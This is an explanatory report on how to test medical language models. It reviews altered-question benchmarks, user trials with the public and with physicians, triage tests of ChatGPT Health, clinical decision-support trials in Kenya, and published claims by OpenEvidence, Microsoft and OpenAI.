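An evaluator can also keep the patient's details but remove the correct option. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi and colleagues (2025) replaced the correct option in MedQA questions with "None of the other answers" and kept 68 questions that still made sense to a clinician. A model that knows why the other options are wrong should pick the new one. All six models scored lower on the changed questions. DeepSeek-R1 lost 9 points and o3-mini lost 16, while the four models that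 did not reason at length before answering lost 26 to 38.

*Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams*, published in June 2026, made the same change on a far larger scale, along with three others. It drew on about 38,000 questions from licensing and specialist exams, some of them in both Polish and English, and altered 68% of the questions. Three of the four changes kept a fixed set of answers or statements to choose from. Across those three, the score of the best of the 21 models, Qwen3.5 122B, fell by 28 points in English and 31 in Polish.

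The table shows the results on the final exam for medical graduates when "None of the answers is correct" replaced the right option.

| Model | English, original | English, altered | Polish, original | Polish, altered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5 122B | 89.0% | 57.0% | 88.3% | 52.8% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 77.9% | 29.8% | 76.4% | 37.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.6% | 14.1% | 78.4% | 12.6% |
| MedGemma 27B | 76.4% | 14.5% | 75.7% | 10.2% |
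| MediPhi | 63.5% | 20.1% | 33.5% | 61.0% |

Llama and MedGemma scored below the 20% expected from random guessing. Lack of knowledge alone would not explain this, so they must have been avoiding the "none" option, perhaps because it is so rarely right in the exams they trained on. For these two models, the altered test mostly measured their tendency to pick that option.

MediPhi, a small medical model, had the opposite tendency, at least in Polish, where its score nearly doubled on the altered questions. The study attributes this to MediPhi choosing "none" far too readily. Someone who saw only the altered Polish scores would conclude that MediPhi was the best model in the table. To catch both tendencies, an evaluator can replace a wrong option with "none" in some questions and keep the right answer, so that a model that always picks "none" will get those questions wrong.

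The drops may also be larger than in normal use. The Polish study restricted most replies to a letter or a few numbers, so the models could not write out their reasoning first. In Bedi and colleagues' test, the two models that reasoned had the smallest drops. That test compared only six models, which also differed in other ways, but it suggests that evaluators should let a model reason if clinicians will use it that way.

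### When the altered question is harder

The two other changes behind the 28-to-31-point figure made the questions harder even for someone who knows the subject. Some exam questions list several statements and offer combinations of them as answers, such as "1 and 3". The study removed the combinations and asked the model to name every true statement, with no credit for a partly correct list. On the English exam for medical graduates, Qwen3.5 122B's score fell from 83.5% to 63.0% as a result.

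Suppose a question has five statements and a model judges each one correctly 90% of the time. The chance of getting all five right is 0.9⁵, or 59%. The same model could do much better if it chose from a list of combinations, because being sure of one or two statements is often enough to rule out the wrong ones. Blind guessing also succeeds about 3% of the time instead of 20%. A score could therefore drop 20 points even if the original question accurately measured what the model knows. The study reports no scores from doctors on the altered questions, so we can't tell whether theirs would drop as much.

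Removing the right answer can also spoil a question. Many exam questions ask for the *most likely* diagnosis or the *best* next step. If the best step is gone, the second-best may still be reasonable, and a doctor might well choose it over "none". Bedi and colleagues had a clinician check each question for this problem. The Polish study selected its questions with text-matching rules, which it says may have let some unsuitable ones through.

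Its fourth change made the questions open-ended, so scores depended on who marked the answers. Qwen3.5 122B averaged 63.1% when another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, did the marking. On 743 answers from four smaller models, DeepSeek accepted 270 and medical experts accepted 220. The experts also threw out 167 of the 1,200 items they received because the question was invalid, a flaw that altering a question doesn't fix.

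Memorized answers don't seem to be the main reason for the drops. The study checked six models for exposure to exams from 2015, 2020 and 2026 and found no sign of greater exposure to the older exams.

### When guessing is sensible

Guessing from the options is also what good students do. An exam that gives a point for a right answer and takes nothing away for a wrong one rewards it. Even if each wrong answer cost t points and declining cost nothing, a model whose guesses are right with probability p should still guess whenever

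p > t × (1 − p)

GPT-5 guessed the image questions with 37.7% accuracy, so declining would have raised its expected score only if each wrong answer lost more than 0.6 points. A test that never penalizes errors can't show that a model is unable to decline. To find that out, the evaluator has to tell the model that it may decline and that wrong answers are heavily penalized.

But Gu and colleagues also found that some of the models' explanations described features of images the models had never received, which this defence doesn't cover. If a doctor asks about an X-ray but forgets to attach it, a reply such as "without the image, pneumonia is the most common cause" would probably alert them to the mistake, but a reply that describes a shadow in the left lung could mislead them badly. A hospital should therefore read the explanations for questions with missing information, including the ones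 the model got right.

### Do newer models still do this?

All the models in these studies are at least one generation old or were never the strongest available. The Polish study did not test flagship commercial models such as Claude or GPT-5. Nobody seems to have repeated the image or fictional-organ tests with GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1 and published the results. The closest published work is Nananukul and Kejriwal's September 2026 test without answer choices, in which average accuracy also fell sharply.

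Better models' scores probably fall less when the questions are changed. In the Polish study's English exam for medical graduates, replacing the right answer with "none" lowered Qwen3.5's score by 48 points in its 9-billion-weight version, 41 in the 35-billion version and 32 in the 122-billion version. But this is only one family of models, and even the largest version lost a third of its score. A buyer can't assume that GPT-6 Astra has GPT-5's weaknesses, or that it has overcome them.

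Once altered questions are public, developers could also train on them, which would raise scores on those edits but not necessarily on others. Testers can respond by generating new edits during the test. The Munich Center for Machine Learning (MCML, 2026) describes one such method, DAS, in a note on a July 2026 Nature Health paper by its researchers. According to the note, DAS can reveal weaknesses that fixed benchmarks may overlook, and the code and data are available.

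### Running the test on a new model

A hospital's own test should use edits that resemble what happens in its work. If clinicians will type free-text questions, the test should include missing laboratory results and unfamiliar brand names, but it need not reorder answer options. *Robustness tests for biomedical foundation models should tailor to specifications* (Xian, Baker and colleagues) recommends matching the tests to the priorities of the task and setting out in advance what the model has to withstand. Before testing, the hospital should write down for each edit whether the answer ought to stay the same, change, or become "I can't tell", and what failure rate it would accept.

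A test that edits questions should also check that the model can follow the answer format, which can affect scores more than any edit. An earlier test on the Polish exams included a sample answer in its instructions, and models tended to choose the letter in the sample. With simpler instructions and restricted replies, Meditron3 70B's average rose from 16.8% to 55.8%, and Qwen3.5 9B's score on the English exam for medical graduates rose from 2.4% to 78.5%.

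The next step is to run the unaltered questions twice. Some answers will change even without an edit, so a drop in score after an edit is meaningful only if it is clearly larger than the difference between the two runs.

The number of questions needed depends on how many answers change in either direction. Let b be the number of questions the model got right before the edit and wrong after it, c the number that went the other way, and n the total. Then

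drop = (b − c) ÷ n

margin of error ≈ 1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)² ÷ n) ÷ n

In the reordering test, the number of answers that got worse exceeded the number that got better by 10 out of 175, a drop of 5.7 points. If 25 got worse and 15 got better, the margin of error is 7.0 points, so the drop could be chance. Gu and colleagues do not report these two counts, but the drop would be statistically significant only if at most 26 answers had changed in total. So few changes seem unlikely for a model that was mostly guessing.

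If about a fifth of the answers change, a hospital needs roughly 150 questions for an 80% chance of detecting a true drop of 10 points, and more than 600 for a drop of 5. Comparing different models also takes large samples. Cortico's *MedSafe-Dx v0.3*, which scores models on new cases without altering them, used 900 cases and still could not tell the top five apart. In order, they were Claude Opus 5.5 (73.5), Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro (68.5).

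Doctors should answer the altered questions too, because some edits make a question harder for everyone. No doctor should see both versions of the same question, so the hospital can split its doctors into two groups. One group answers the first half of the questions in their original form and the second half altered, and the other group does the reverse. The hospital can then subtract the doctors' drop in score from the model's. If the model falls from 90% to 60% and the doctors fall from 80% to 70%, the model has lost 20 points more than the added difficulty would explain. When an edit removes essential information, the hospital can compare scores on the altered questions directly. A model that scores far above the doctors on these questions is probably using cues or memory.

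Edits are especially useful for rare diseases, where many test cases come from published reports. An evaluator can delete the one feature that distinguishes a syndrome from similar ones, or replace it with a feature of a similar syndrome. If the model still names the original disease with full confidence, it may be reproducing the diagnosis from the published report. A clinic that treats thirty such diseases will struggle to find 150 patients, and may be tempted to write five edited versions of each of thirty cases. The margin of error for those 150 questions should still be calculated from the thirty patients.

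## Testing clinical tasks with clinicians and patients

When researchers test a model on MedQA or on rare-disease cases, they give it a tidy description and grade the reply. A real patient has to decide what to type and then what to do about the answer. The patient may leave out a crucial symptom. A doctor may paste in notes full of shorthand such as "AVSS", which hardly appears on the web. The model may name the right disease but advise waiting two days when the patient needs an ambulance, or the patient may misread good advice. In each case, the model could have learned the relevant medicine and still not help the patient. To catch these failures, researchers need tests in which people use the model, or at least tests that grade its advice on what to do next.

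### Members of the public with a chatbot

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, ran a preregistered randomized trial with 1,298 adults in the UK between August and October 2024. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, with conditions ranging from a common cold to a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain). They agreed on the best course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions someone in each situation should consider.

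The team randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group. The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, which was mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. Each participant worked through up to two scenarios, giving 600 responses per group. They chose a course of action and named the conditions behind their choice, and the team gave credit if at least one condition was on the doctors' list. The team also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

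| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model named one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant named one in the final answer | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |
| Model alone chose the best course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chose the best course of action | Under 44.2% | Under 44.2% | Under 44.2% |

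The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people using models (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13). If a third of the people using models named one, about 47% of the control group would have done so. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing a course of action. About 43% of all choices were right, compared with 20% expected from guessing, and people in every group tended to underestimate the urgency.

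The team read 30 of the conversations to see how communication failed, and found problems in both directions. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out information needed to identify the condition, and only seven of those participants supplied more later. One person with the gallstones scenario never said where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

Two people given the haemorrhage scenario got opposite advice from GPT-4o. Both described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o recommended emergency care to the one who added that the headache had come on suddenly, and told the other to lie down in a dark room. That detail probably explains some of the difference, which Bean and colleagues present as inconsistency, because sudden onset is the classic warning sign of bleeding around the brain. Its absence doesn't excuse the advice to lie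 down, because a severe headache with a stiff neck can also mean meningitis.

Even when a model named a relevant condition, participants often left it out of their answers. At most about half of the conversations that contained a right suggestion led to a right answer. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and 34.0% of these were on the doctors' list. Of the conditions that participants then named, 38.7% were on the list, so participants did little better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random.

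Part of the gap between models and people may come from the scoring. Participants named 1.33 conditions on average, and a longer list has more chances of matching the doctors'. Participants were also acting out a scenario for £2.25, and someone with a real headache might try harder or panic. All three models are now old. Bean and colleagues expect newer ones to score higher on medical benchmarks but are unsure whether people using them would do better.

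The scenarios covered common conditions, and the researchers say results might differ for rare ones. A patient with a rare disease is probably even less likely to know which symptoms to mention. But a web search would also help such a patient less, so a chatbot might compare better with the control group than it did in this study.

Two tests without human participants failed to predict how well real people would do with the models. The team scored the models on 236 MedQA questions about the same conditions, and in several cases a model scored above 80% while participants using it succeeded less than 20% of the time. They also replaced the participants with GPT-4o, instructed to act as a patient without medical knowledge. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did, and they did poorly on different scenarios than people did. A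 hospital that tests a patient chatbot only on simulated patients is therefore likely to overestimate how well it works with real ones.

### ChatGPT Health and the wrong urgency

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer health service, in January 2026. Ramaswamy and colleagues at Mount Sinai tested it that month, when it seems to have run on a version of GPT-5 mini. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026) describes the test, which used 60 short cases that clinicians wrote across 21 areas of medicine. Three physicians independently classified each case as non-urgent, semi-urgent, urgent or emergency. The team presented each case under 16 conditions, which varied details such as the patient's race and gender or whether the description played down the symptoms, and collected 960 responses.

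ChatGPT Health rated 52% of the emergencies as less urgent than the physicians did. These cases included diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, and the early stages of respiratory failure. AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* reports that in one such case ChatGPT Health advised seeking an evaluation within 24 to 48 hours. It recognised textbook emergencies such as stroke and anaphylaxis, but overrated the urgency of 65% of the non-urgent cases. The figures in the abstract, 35% for non-urgent cases and 48% for emergencies, are the shares it rated correctly, not failure rates.

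Healthcare Brew (2026) notes that ChatGPT Health sent no one without an emergency to the emergency room. Typically it told people who only needed rest to make a doctor's appointment. Accuracy was highest for the two middle levels, as one would expect from a system that leans towards moderate advice whatever the case. Such advice wastes some appointments when given to people who only need rest, but it can lead to deaths when given to people with emergencies.

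Playing the symptoms down had a large effect. epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high‑risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026) gives an odds ratio of 11.7 for a shift towards less urgent care, which would raise a 10% chance of such a shift to about 57%. The team found no significant effect of race or gender.

OpenAI objected to the design. Its spokesperson told Healthcare Brew that the study "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold". According to Medical Economics, the company said that it built the service for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, and that only a limited number of people had access to it. (The figure of 40 million daily users in Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* therefore probably refers to ChatGPT as a whole.)

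Other researchers have also criticised the format. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) revisits the test with rewritten cases and argues that the way evaluators pose the question accounts for part of the failure rate. An earlier version attributed the failures to the format instead of the model's capability, a stronger claim than the new title makes. This work had no human participants either.

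A later benchmark also suggests that the score depends on the test. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (Marimuthu, Shraga and colleagues, 2026) measured 84.6% accuracy for ChatGPT Health but found substantial fabrication in 69.2% of its explanations. The reported percentages are all consistent with a set of 39 cases, so each case would be worth 2.6 points. A more structured prompt lowered one small model's score by 20.5% and raised another's by 15.4%.

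So 52% is a poor estimate of how often ChatGPT Health would underrate a real emergency. The 960 responses also come from just 60 cases, only a fraction of which are emergencies. But OpenAI's objection depends on conversation helping, and in the Oxford trial the models did worse in conversation with people than when given the whole scenario at once. People with medical training wrote the ChatGPT Health cases, and a frightened patient would probably write a less useful description.

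One of the failures also seems unrelated to missing information. Digital Health Insights describes a case of early respiratory failure in which ChatGPT Health explained the danger correctly but still advised the patient to wait, an error that a test of medical facts alone would not have detected.

### Harm by omission

Diagnosis and triage are only part of clinical work. *MedHELM* (Bedi, Cui and colleagues, 2025) divides clinical tasks into five categories, which are supporting clinical decisions, writing notes, communicating with patients, assisting research, and administration. The models tested, including DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini, generally did better at writing notes and explaining things to patients than at supporting decisions or handling administration. A high MedQA score is therefore a weak reason to choose a model for a task such as sorting referrals. An earlier review led by Bedi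 found that only about 5% of studies of language models in health care had used data from real patients.

For *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark from real questions that primary care doctors at Stanford had sent to specialists in 2023 and 2024. The team altered details so that nobody could identify the patients. The benchmark has 100 cases in ten specialties and ten variants of each. For every case, the team listed actions a doctor might take, 4,249 in all, and three physicians rated each action from 1 to 9. A 9 means that omitting the action could cause severe harm, and a 1 means that taking it could. The results below are from the study's mid-2026 version.

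In one case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma had a severe reaction to an infusion of the drug nivolumab, and her next dose was due in two weeks. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the dose and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro advised going ahead with a slower infusion and extra medication. Gemini's advice was an error of commission, which means it recommended something harmful. Failing to mention a test or treatment the patient needs would be an error of omission.

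Across 20 language models and four clinical tools with retrieval, the share of cases with potential for severe harm ranged from 2.9% to 24.6%. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. They are hard for a busy doctor to catch, because an incomplete plan looks much like a complete one. (The clinical tools had the lowest rates, which is a matter for the next section.)

The team also scored a hypothetical doctor who does nothing, and found potential for severe harm in 37% of cases. Even the worst model had a lower rate, though only by about a third. This comparison matters where patients wait months for a specialist, but less so in a clinic where the alternative to the model is a competent doctor.

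Severe errors dominate the overall scores, because the team weighted mild, moderate and severe harms 1, 8 and 24. Suppose a case calls for three actions whose omission would cause mild harm and one whose omission would cause severe harm. A model that recommends only the three minor ones gets

recall = (1 + 1 + 1) ÷ (1 + 1 + 1 + 24) = 11%

although it listed three of the four actions. (Recall here is the weighted share of needed actions that the model recommended.)

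These rates describe potential rather than observed harm. The program that graded the answers often counted an action as missing when it was only implicit in the answer, and many omissions concerned counselling or follow-up, which doctors might arrange without being told. On the other hand, the team counted a harm as severe only when all three physicians rated it severe. The cases came from outpatient care, so the rates may not apply to hospital wards.

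### Doctors with a model

Wu and colleagues also ran a randomized study in April 2026 with 101 general physicians in the US. Each physician wrote plans for six of the cases: two using ordinary reference works, two using GPT-5.4 in a chat window, and two using any tool they liked. Their plans scored modestly higher on average when they had access to AI, but plans from leading models alone scored higher still.

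The physicians lost much of the potential benefit in the same way as the public did in Oxford. When they used GPT-5.4, they sent it an average of 1.8 messages and often left its good recommendations out of their plans. If they had added everything it recommended, their plans would have scored higher than both the plans they wrote and GPT-5.4's responses to them. The scoring may exaggerate their shortfall, though, because doctors lose credit for routine advice they consider too obvious to write down.

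Bean and colleagues cite an earlier study in which language models did not improve physicians' clinical reasoning, and another in which AI did not help radiologists read chest X-rays, although the AI alone did better than the radiologists.

The largest studies of language models in live care come from Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship, see most of the patients. Penda's tool, AI Consult, sends their notes to GPT-4o as they work and returns a green, yellow or red signal. Officers must read a red alert before continuing but don't have to follow it.

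In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), Penda and OpenAI compared 39,849 visits to clinical officers with and without the tool. Researchers in Kenya and the UK then ran a randomized trial from April to July 2025 (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). No one from OpenAI was on the team, but it included three Penda staff from the first study, two of whom hold stock options in Penda. The trial randomized 103 clinical officers and analysed data from 9,347 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which covered unresolved symptoms that brought the patient back, unplanned emergency care, and safety events such as a missed diagnosis or death.

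| Study | Outcome measured | Result with the model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wu and colleagues | Quality of written plans | Modest improvement |
| Korom and colleagues | Errors that physicians found in visit records | 16% fewer diagnostic and 13% fewer treatment errors |
| Korom and colleagues | Patients who said they were not feeling better | 3.8%, against 4.3% without it (not significant) |
| Agweyu and colleagues | Appropriate diagnosis in the notes | Odds 1.74 times as high |
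| Agweyu and colleagues | Median length of visit | 11 minutes, the same as without it |
| Agweyu and colleagues | Treatment failure within 14 days | 2.2%, against 2.0% without it (not significant) |

The reductions in errors are large in absolute terms. In the first study, there was one fewer diagnostic error for every 18.1 visits and one fewer treatment error for every 13.9. Combined with the percentages in the table, these figures imply that physicians found diagnostic errors in roughly a third of visits without the tool and treatment errors in more than half. Officers also seemed to learn from the tool, since the share of visits starting with a red alert fell from 45% to 35% during the study.

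But the physicians judged the errors from the written record. If AI Consult prompts an officer to record a question that she had already asked, her care looks better even though it hasn't changed. In the trial, officers could copy the tool's suggestions into their notes. Changes in note-taking can't explain all of the evidence, because officers with the tool spent about $0.15 less per patient on antibiotics, while GPT-4o cost about $0.04.

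Treatment failures were slightly more common with the tool, but after adjustment for the clinic and the officer, the odds ratio was 0.77, which favours the tool. The adjustment matters because the groups had treated very different numbers of patients at some clinics. At one, 585 patients saw an officer without the tool and only 90 saw one with it. The confidence interval (0.55 to 1.08) still includes no effect. The team had planned the trial to detect a halving of failures from 2% to 1%, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. Their estimate ranges from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

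Officers often didn't follow the alerts, as in the other studies. A panel of Kenyan physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 91.8% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Officers followed only 19.5% in full and ignored 23.2%. In 71.6% of cases, the panel considered the officer unjustified in how far they followed the alert.

The NIHR Birmingham Biomedical Research Centre calls the tool safe in its summary of the trial. No serious event appeared to result from the tool, and 14 patients in its group died or went to hospital, compared with 17 in the other group. Agweyu and colleagues are more cautious, warning in their discussion that the trial was too small to rule out rare severe harms. They estimate that detecting modest differences in rare events would require more than 100,000 patients.

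A trial of this size can also miss rare benefits. Michigan Public (2026) reports that Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, said AI Consult helped her catch a heart murmur in an infant she would otherwise have sent home. A specialist then traced the murmur to a congenital heart defect. One case doesn't show how often this happens, but a few like it among thousands of visits for coughs and fevers would barely change a failure rate of 2%.

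### How many patients a rare disease needs

The same arithmetic makes ordinary clinical trials almost useless for finding gaps in a model's knowledge of rare diseases. A disease that affects one person in 2,000 would have affected about five of the 9,347 patients in Kenya, if they resembled the general population. An ultra-rare disease would almost certainly have affected none. The 14-day follow-up was also too short, since a missed rare disease usually takes years to come to light.

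Suppose researchers want to know whether a model raises the share of patients with a given rare disease who get the right diagnosis from p₁ to p₂. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Detecting a rise from 20% to 40% takes about 80 patients with the disease per group, or 160 in total. If one visitor in 2,000 has the disease, the trial has to enrol about 320,000 people, and if one in a million has it, about 160 million. Assigning whole clinicians to each group, as in Kenya, would raise both figures, because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar outcomes.

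Pooling all rare diseases reduces the number of visits the trial would need. Nearly 4% of people worldwide have one, but most of their visits are about something else or come after the diagnosis. If one visit in 1,000 offered a chance to spot an undiagnosed rare disease (an invented figure), the trial would need 160,000 visits. Researchers still couldn't draw conclusions about any single disease.

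Researchers can avoid most of this by starting with patients whose diagnosis is already known. A genetics clinic could take the notes from each patient's first appointment, remove anything written after the diagnosis, and run the model on them without affecting anyone's care. Such a test can reveal a gap with dozens of patients instead of hundreds of thousands, but it can't show whether the model would have changed what the doctor did.

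To find that out, the clinic could give the same cases to doctors with and without the model, as Wu and colleagues did with their own cases. Their study produced 202 plans per group. With rare-disease cases, that many answers would be enough to detect a rise in correct diagnoses from 20% to about 32%. If answers to the same case tend to agree, the rise would have to be somewhat larger to be detected.

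Whichever cases it uses, the clinic should do as Bean and colleagues did and record whether the model names the disease when given the complete case, whether it names the disease while a doctor is using it, and whether the doctor's final answer includes it. If the model fails on the complete case, the clinic can name the disease and ask the model to describe it. A poor description suggests that the model lacks the knowledge, and a good one suggests that it failed to connect the patient's features to the disease. If the model succeeds on the complete case but not with the doctor, the doctor probably left something out when describing the case. If the model named the disease to the doctor but the doctor's final answer didn't include it, a model with more medical knowledge would not have helped.

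Small numbers limit even this approach. If a model misses none of n patients, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n, at 95% confidence. A clinic that tests a model on one patient with each of thirty diseases and sees no misses can't rule out a miss rate of one in ten, and it has learned very little about any one disease.

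## Weighing a published claim of clinical reliability

Buyers often first hear of a medical model through an announcement, such as a perfect exam score or a win over doctors. To weigh such a claim, they can first state it in full, including the product and version, the patients, the users, the intended use, and the alternative it is supposed to beat. They can then describe the evidence in the same terms. Wherever the two descriptions differ, they have to assume that the evidence still supports the claim. The table lists the usual assumptions. Its last column needs particular care because outsiders mostly can't check it.

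| Step in the argument | How it can fail | What it assumes about the training data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From the test questions to new ones of the same kind | The model remembered the answers | The test questions were absent or made no difference |
| From those questions to the clinic's own | The clinic has other diseases and writes in shorthand | The corpus covered the clinic's diseases and shorthand as well as the test's topics |
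| From the tested system to the product on sale | The version, instructions or search settings differ | The product's model learned from similar text |
| From a good answer to a good decision | People leave out symptoms or ignore advice | Nothing |
| From the comparison in the study to the real alternative | The doctors or rival products worked under unusual limits | No competitor had seen more of the test than another |

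### A perfect licensing-exam score

OpenEvidence makes a search tool that answers doctors' questions from the medical literature. In August 2025, OpenEvidence (2025) announced that it had built "the first AI in history" to score 100% on the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE). As evidence, it linked to its system's explanation of every answer on an official exam. In the announcement, it didn't give the number of questions or say whether any had images.

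OpenEvidence gave more detail about an earlier record, a score above 90% in 2023. It used 325 questions from the official sample exam, which is free to download, and left out those with images. If the 2025 exam was the same one, the questions had been public for three years, and a perfect score is weak evidence of how the system would do on new questions. Even if the system had never seen them, 325 right answers in a row would be compatible with an error rate of almost 1%.

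In September 2025, researchers at NYU Langone Health began testing the OpenEvidence website for a study described below. The website answered 89.6% of 500 MedQA questions correctly, according to TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*. MedQA has different questions and some faulty answer keys, which may explain part of the gap between this result and the perfect score announced in August. The perfect score also may not belong to the product doctors were using, because the August announcement describes "a new AI system" for medical education.

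Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence AI scores 100% on USMLE as company launches free explanation model* reports that OpenEvidence's founder, Daniel Nadler, agreed in an interview that a USMLE score is not the best way to evaluate the product for clinical use. He called the result "strictly applicable" to helping future doctors prepare for the exam. He also said GPT-5 scored 97% in the company's own evaluation, which would be a gap of about ten questions out of 325.

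The 100% score is fairly direct evidence for the claim about exam preparation, although it counts only correct answers and students also need correct explanations. For patient care, the score is evidence of broad textbook knowledge and little else. Readers could easily miss this limit because the same announcement describes OpenEvidence as supporting the clinical decisions of over 40% of US physicians.

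### A system that beat 21 physicians

In June 2025, Microsoft claimed in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025) that the Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO) correctly diagnoses up to 85% of a set of published cases, "a rate more than four times higher than a group of experienced physicians". The program has one language model play a panel of five doctors. One ranks the possible diagnoses, one chooses tests, one argues against the leading diagnosis, one watches the cost, and one checks the panel's work.

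The evidence comes from *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), which turned 304 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine into an interactive test. The physician or program starts with two or three sentences about the patient, then asks questions and orders tests until ready to name a disease. A separate language model has the full case and reveals a finding only when asked for it. If the physician or program orders a test that the published case doesn't mention, this model makes up a plausible result.

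| Who made the diagnosis | Correct | Average cost per case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 21 physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, on a budget | 79.9% | $2,397 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, several panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The 85% figure is accurate, but the version of MAI-DxO that achieved it spent more than twice as much as the physicians. King and Nori also write that the system costs less than physicians, which is true of the budget version. Most of the accuracy came from o3. The panel raised accuracy by at most 7 points, and its clearest benefit was that o3 ordered fewer expensive tests.

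Leakage probably doesn't explain the result. Nori and colleagues held back the 56 newest cases until they had finished designing MAI-DxO, which did about as well on those as on the rest. Most of the 56 were published after the models' training cutoffs. Grading is also less of a problem than it might seem. The grader was o3, the same model that MAI-DxO ran on, but when physicians regraded 112 of the diagnoses, they disagreed with it on only five, and in four of those they thought o3 had been too strict.

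The comparison with physicians is much weaker. Seventeen of the 21 physicians worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. The researchers told them not to use search engines or other online sources, because the cases are online. A family doctor with such a patient would normally look things up and refer the patient to a specialist. The study therefore shows that MAI-DxO did far better than generalists working from memory, on cases that the journal chose partly for their difficulty.

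None of the 304 patients was healthy or had a harmless complaint, so the study couldn't measure false alarms. Suppose 1% of a clinic's patients have a serious disease of this kind. The system identifies 85% of them, but also diagnoses such a disease in 10% of everyone else. The share of its serious diagnoses that are right would be

(0.85 × 0.01) ÷ (0.85 × 0.01 + 0.10 × 0.99) = 8%

The 1% and 10% are invented, and nobody has measured the real false-alarm rate.

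Microsoft admits most of these limits. King and Nori write that the system needs testing on everyday complaints and is "not yet approved for clinical use". The evidence supports their headline claim because they specify both the cases and the group of physicians. But it doesn't support their statement that AI can exceed "any individual physician" in many aspects of clinical reasoning, since no specialist took part.

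### ChatGPT Health and its maker's own benchmark

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) describes the model behind the product as "evaluated against clinical standards using HealthBench" and calls the result "support that people can trust". It also states that the product is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment".

HealthBench is OpenAI's set of 5,000 health conversations. *ClinConsensus* (2026), which presents a rival benchmark, reports that 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for judging replies, with a median of 11 per conversation. GPT-4.1 reads each reply and decides which criteria it meets. Each criterion carries points, which are negative for bad behaviour, and

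score = points for the criteria met ÷ all the positive points available

Suppose a reply about chest pain is graded on three criteria: telling the person to call an ambulance (10 points), asking when the pain began (5) and using plain language (5). A reply that meets the last two but never mentions an ambulance would still score 50%.

Scores depend heavily on the choice of questions and criteria. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 with reasoning scored 67.2% on the full benchmark, 46.2% on a harder subset, and 95.7% on a version limited to criteria that at least two physicians had validated. GPT-4o scored 32.0%, 0.0% and 88.7% on the same three tests. The launch page for ChatGPT Health gives no score.

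"Clinical standards" here means the judgment of the physicians who wrote the criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 physicians' judgments of whether replies met such criteria. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases, and in 25.8% of those about emergency referrals. GPT-4.1 agrees with physicians about as often as they agree among themselves, so replacing it with a single doctor as grader would not make the scores much more reliable. Some of the disagreement is avoidable, since the odds of disagreement were 2.55 times as high when a conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded. Genuine medical uncertainty made no difference to the odds.

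*GAPS* (2025), which offers a competing benchmark, objects that HealthBench has no formal link between its criteria and medical evidence. A model could therefore score well by giving advice that the physicians liked but no guideline supports. An average score can also hide unreliable answers. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) notes that worst-case performance on HealthBench is a third lower, and that models remain unreliable at handling emergencies and asking for missing information.

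OpenAI also writes that it built its physicians' approach "directly into the model". That is a sensible way to improve a health product, but it means HealthBench partly measures how well the model has learned the preferences of the doctors who helped train it. Other developers can train on HealthBench too, because it is public.

OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (June 2026) reports that physicians rated GPT-5.5 Instant's replies to health conversations higher than replies written by other physicians, who had unlimited time and internet access but no AI. This is better evidence than a HealthBench score because people did the grading. But doctors don't usually write chat replies to patients, a limitation OpenAI had acknowledged about an earlier comparison of this kind, according to The Decoder. The result suggests that GPT-5.5 Instant writes better health messages than doctors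 do, but it doesn't show whether the model would handle a consultation better.

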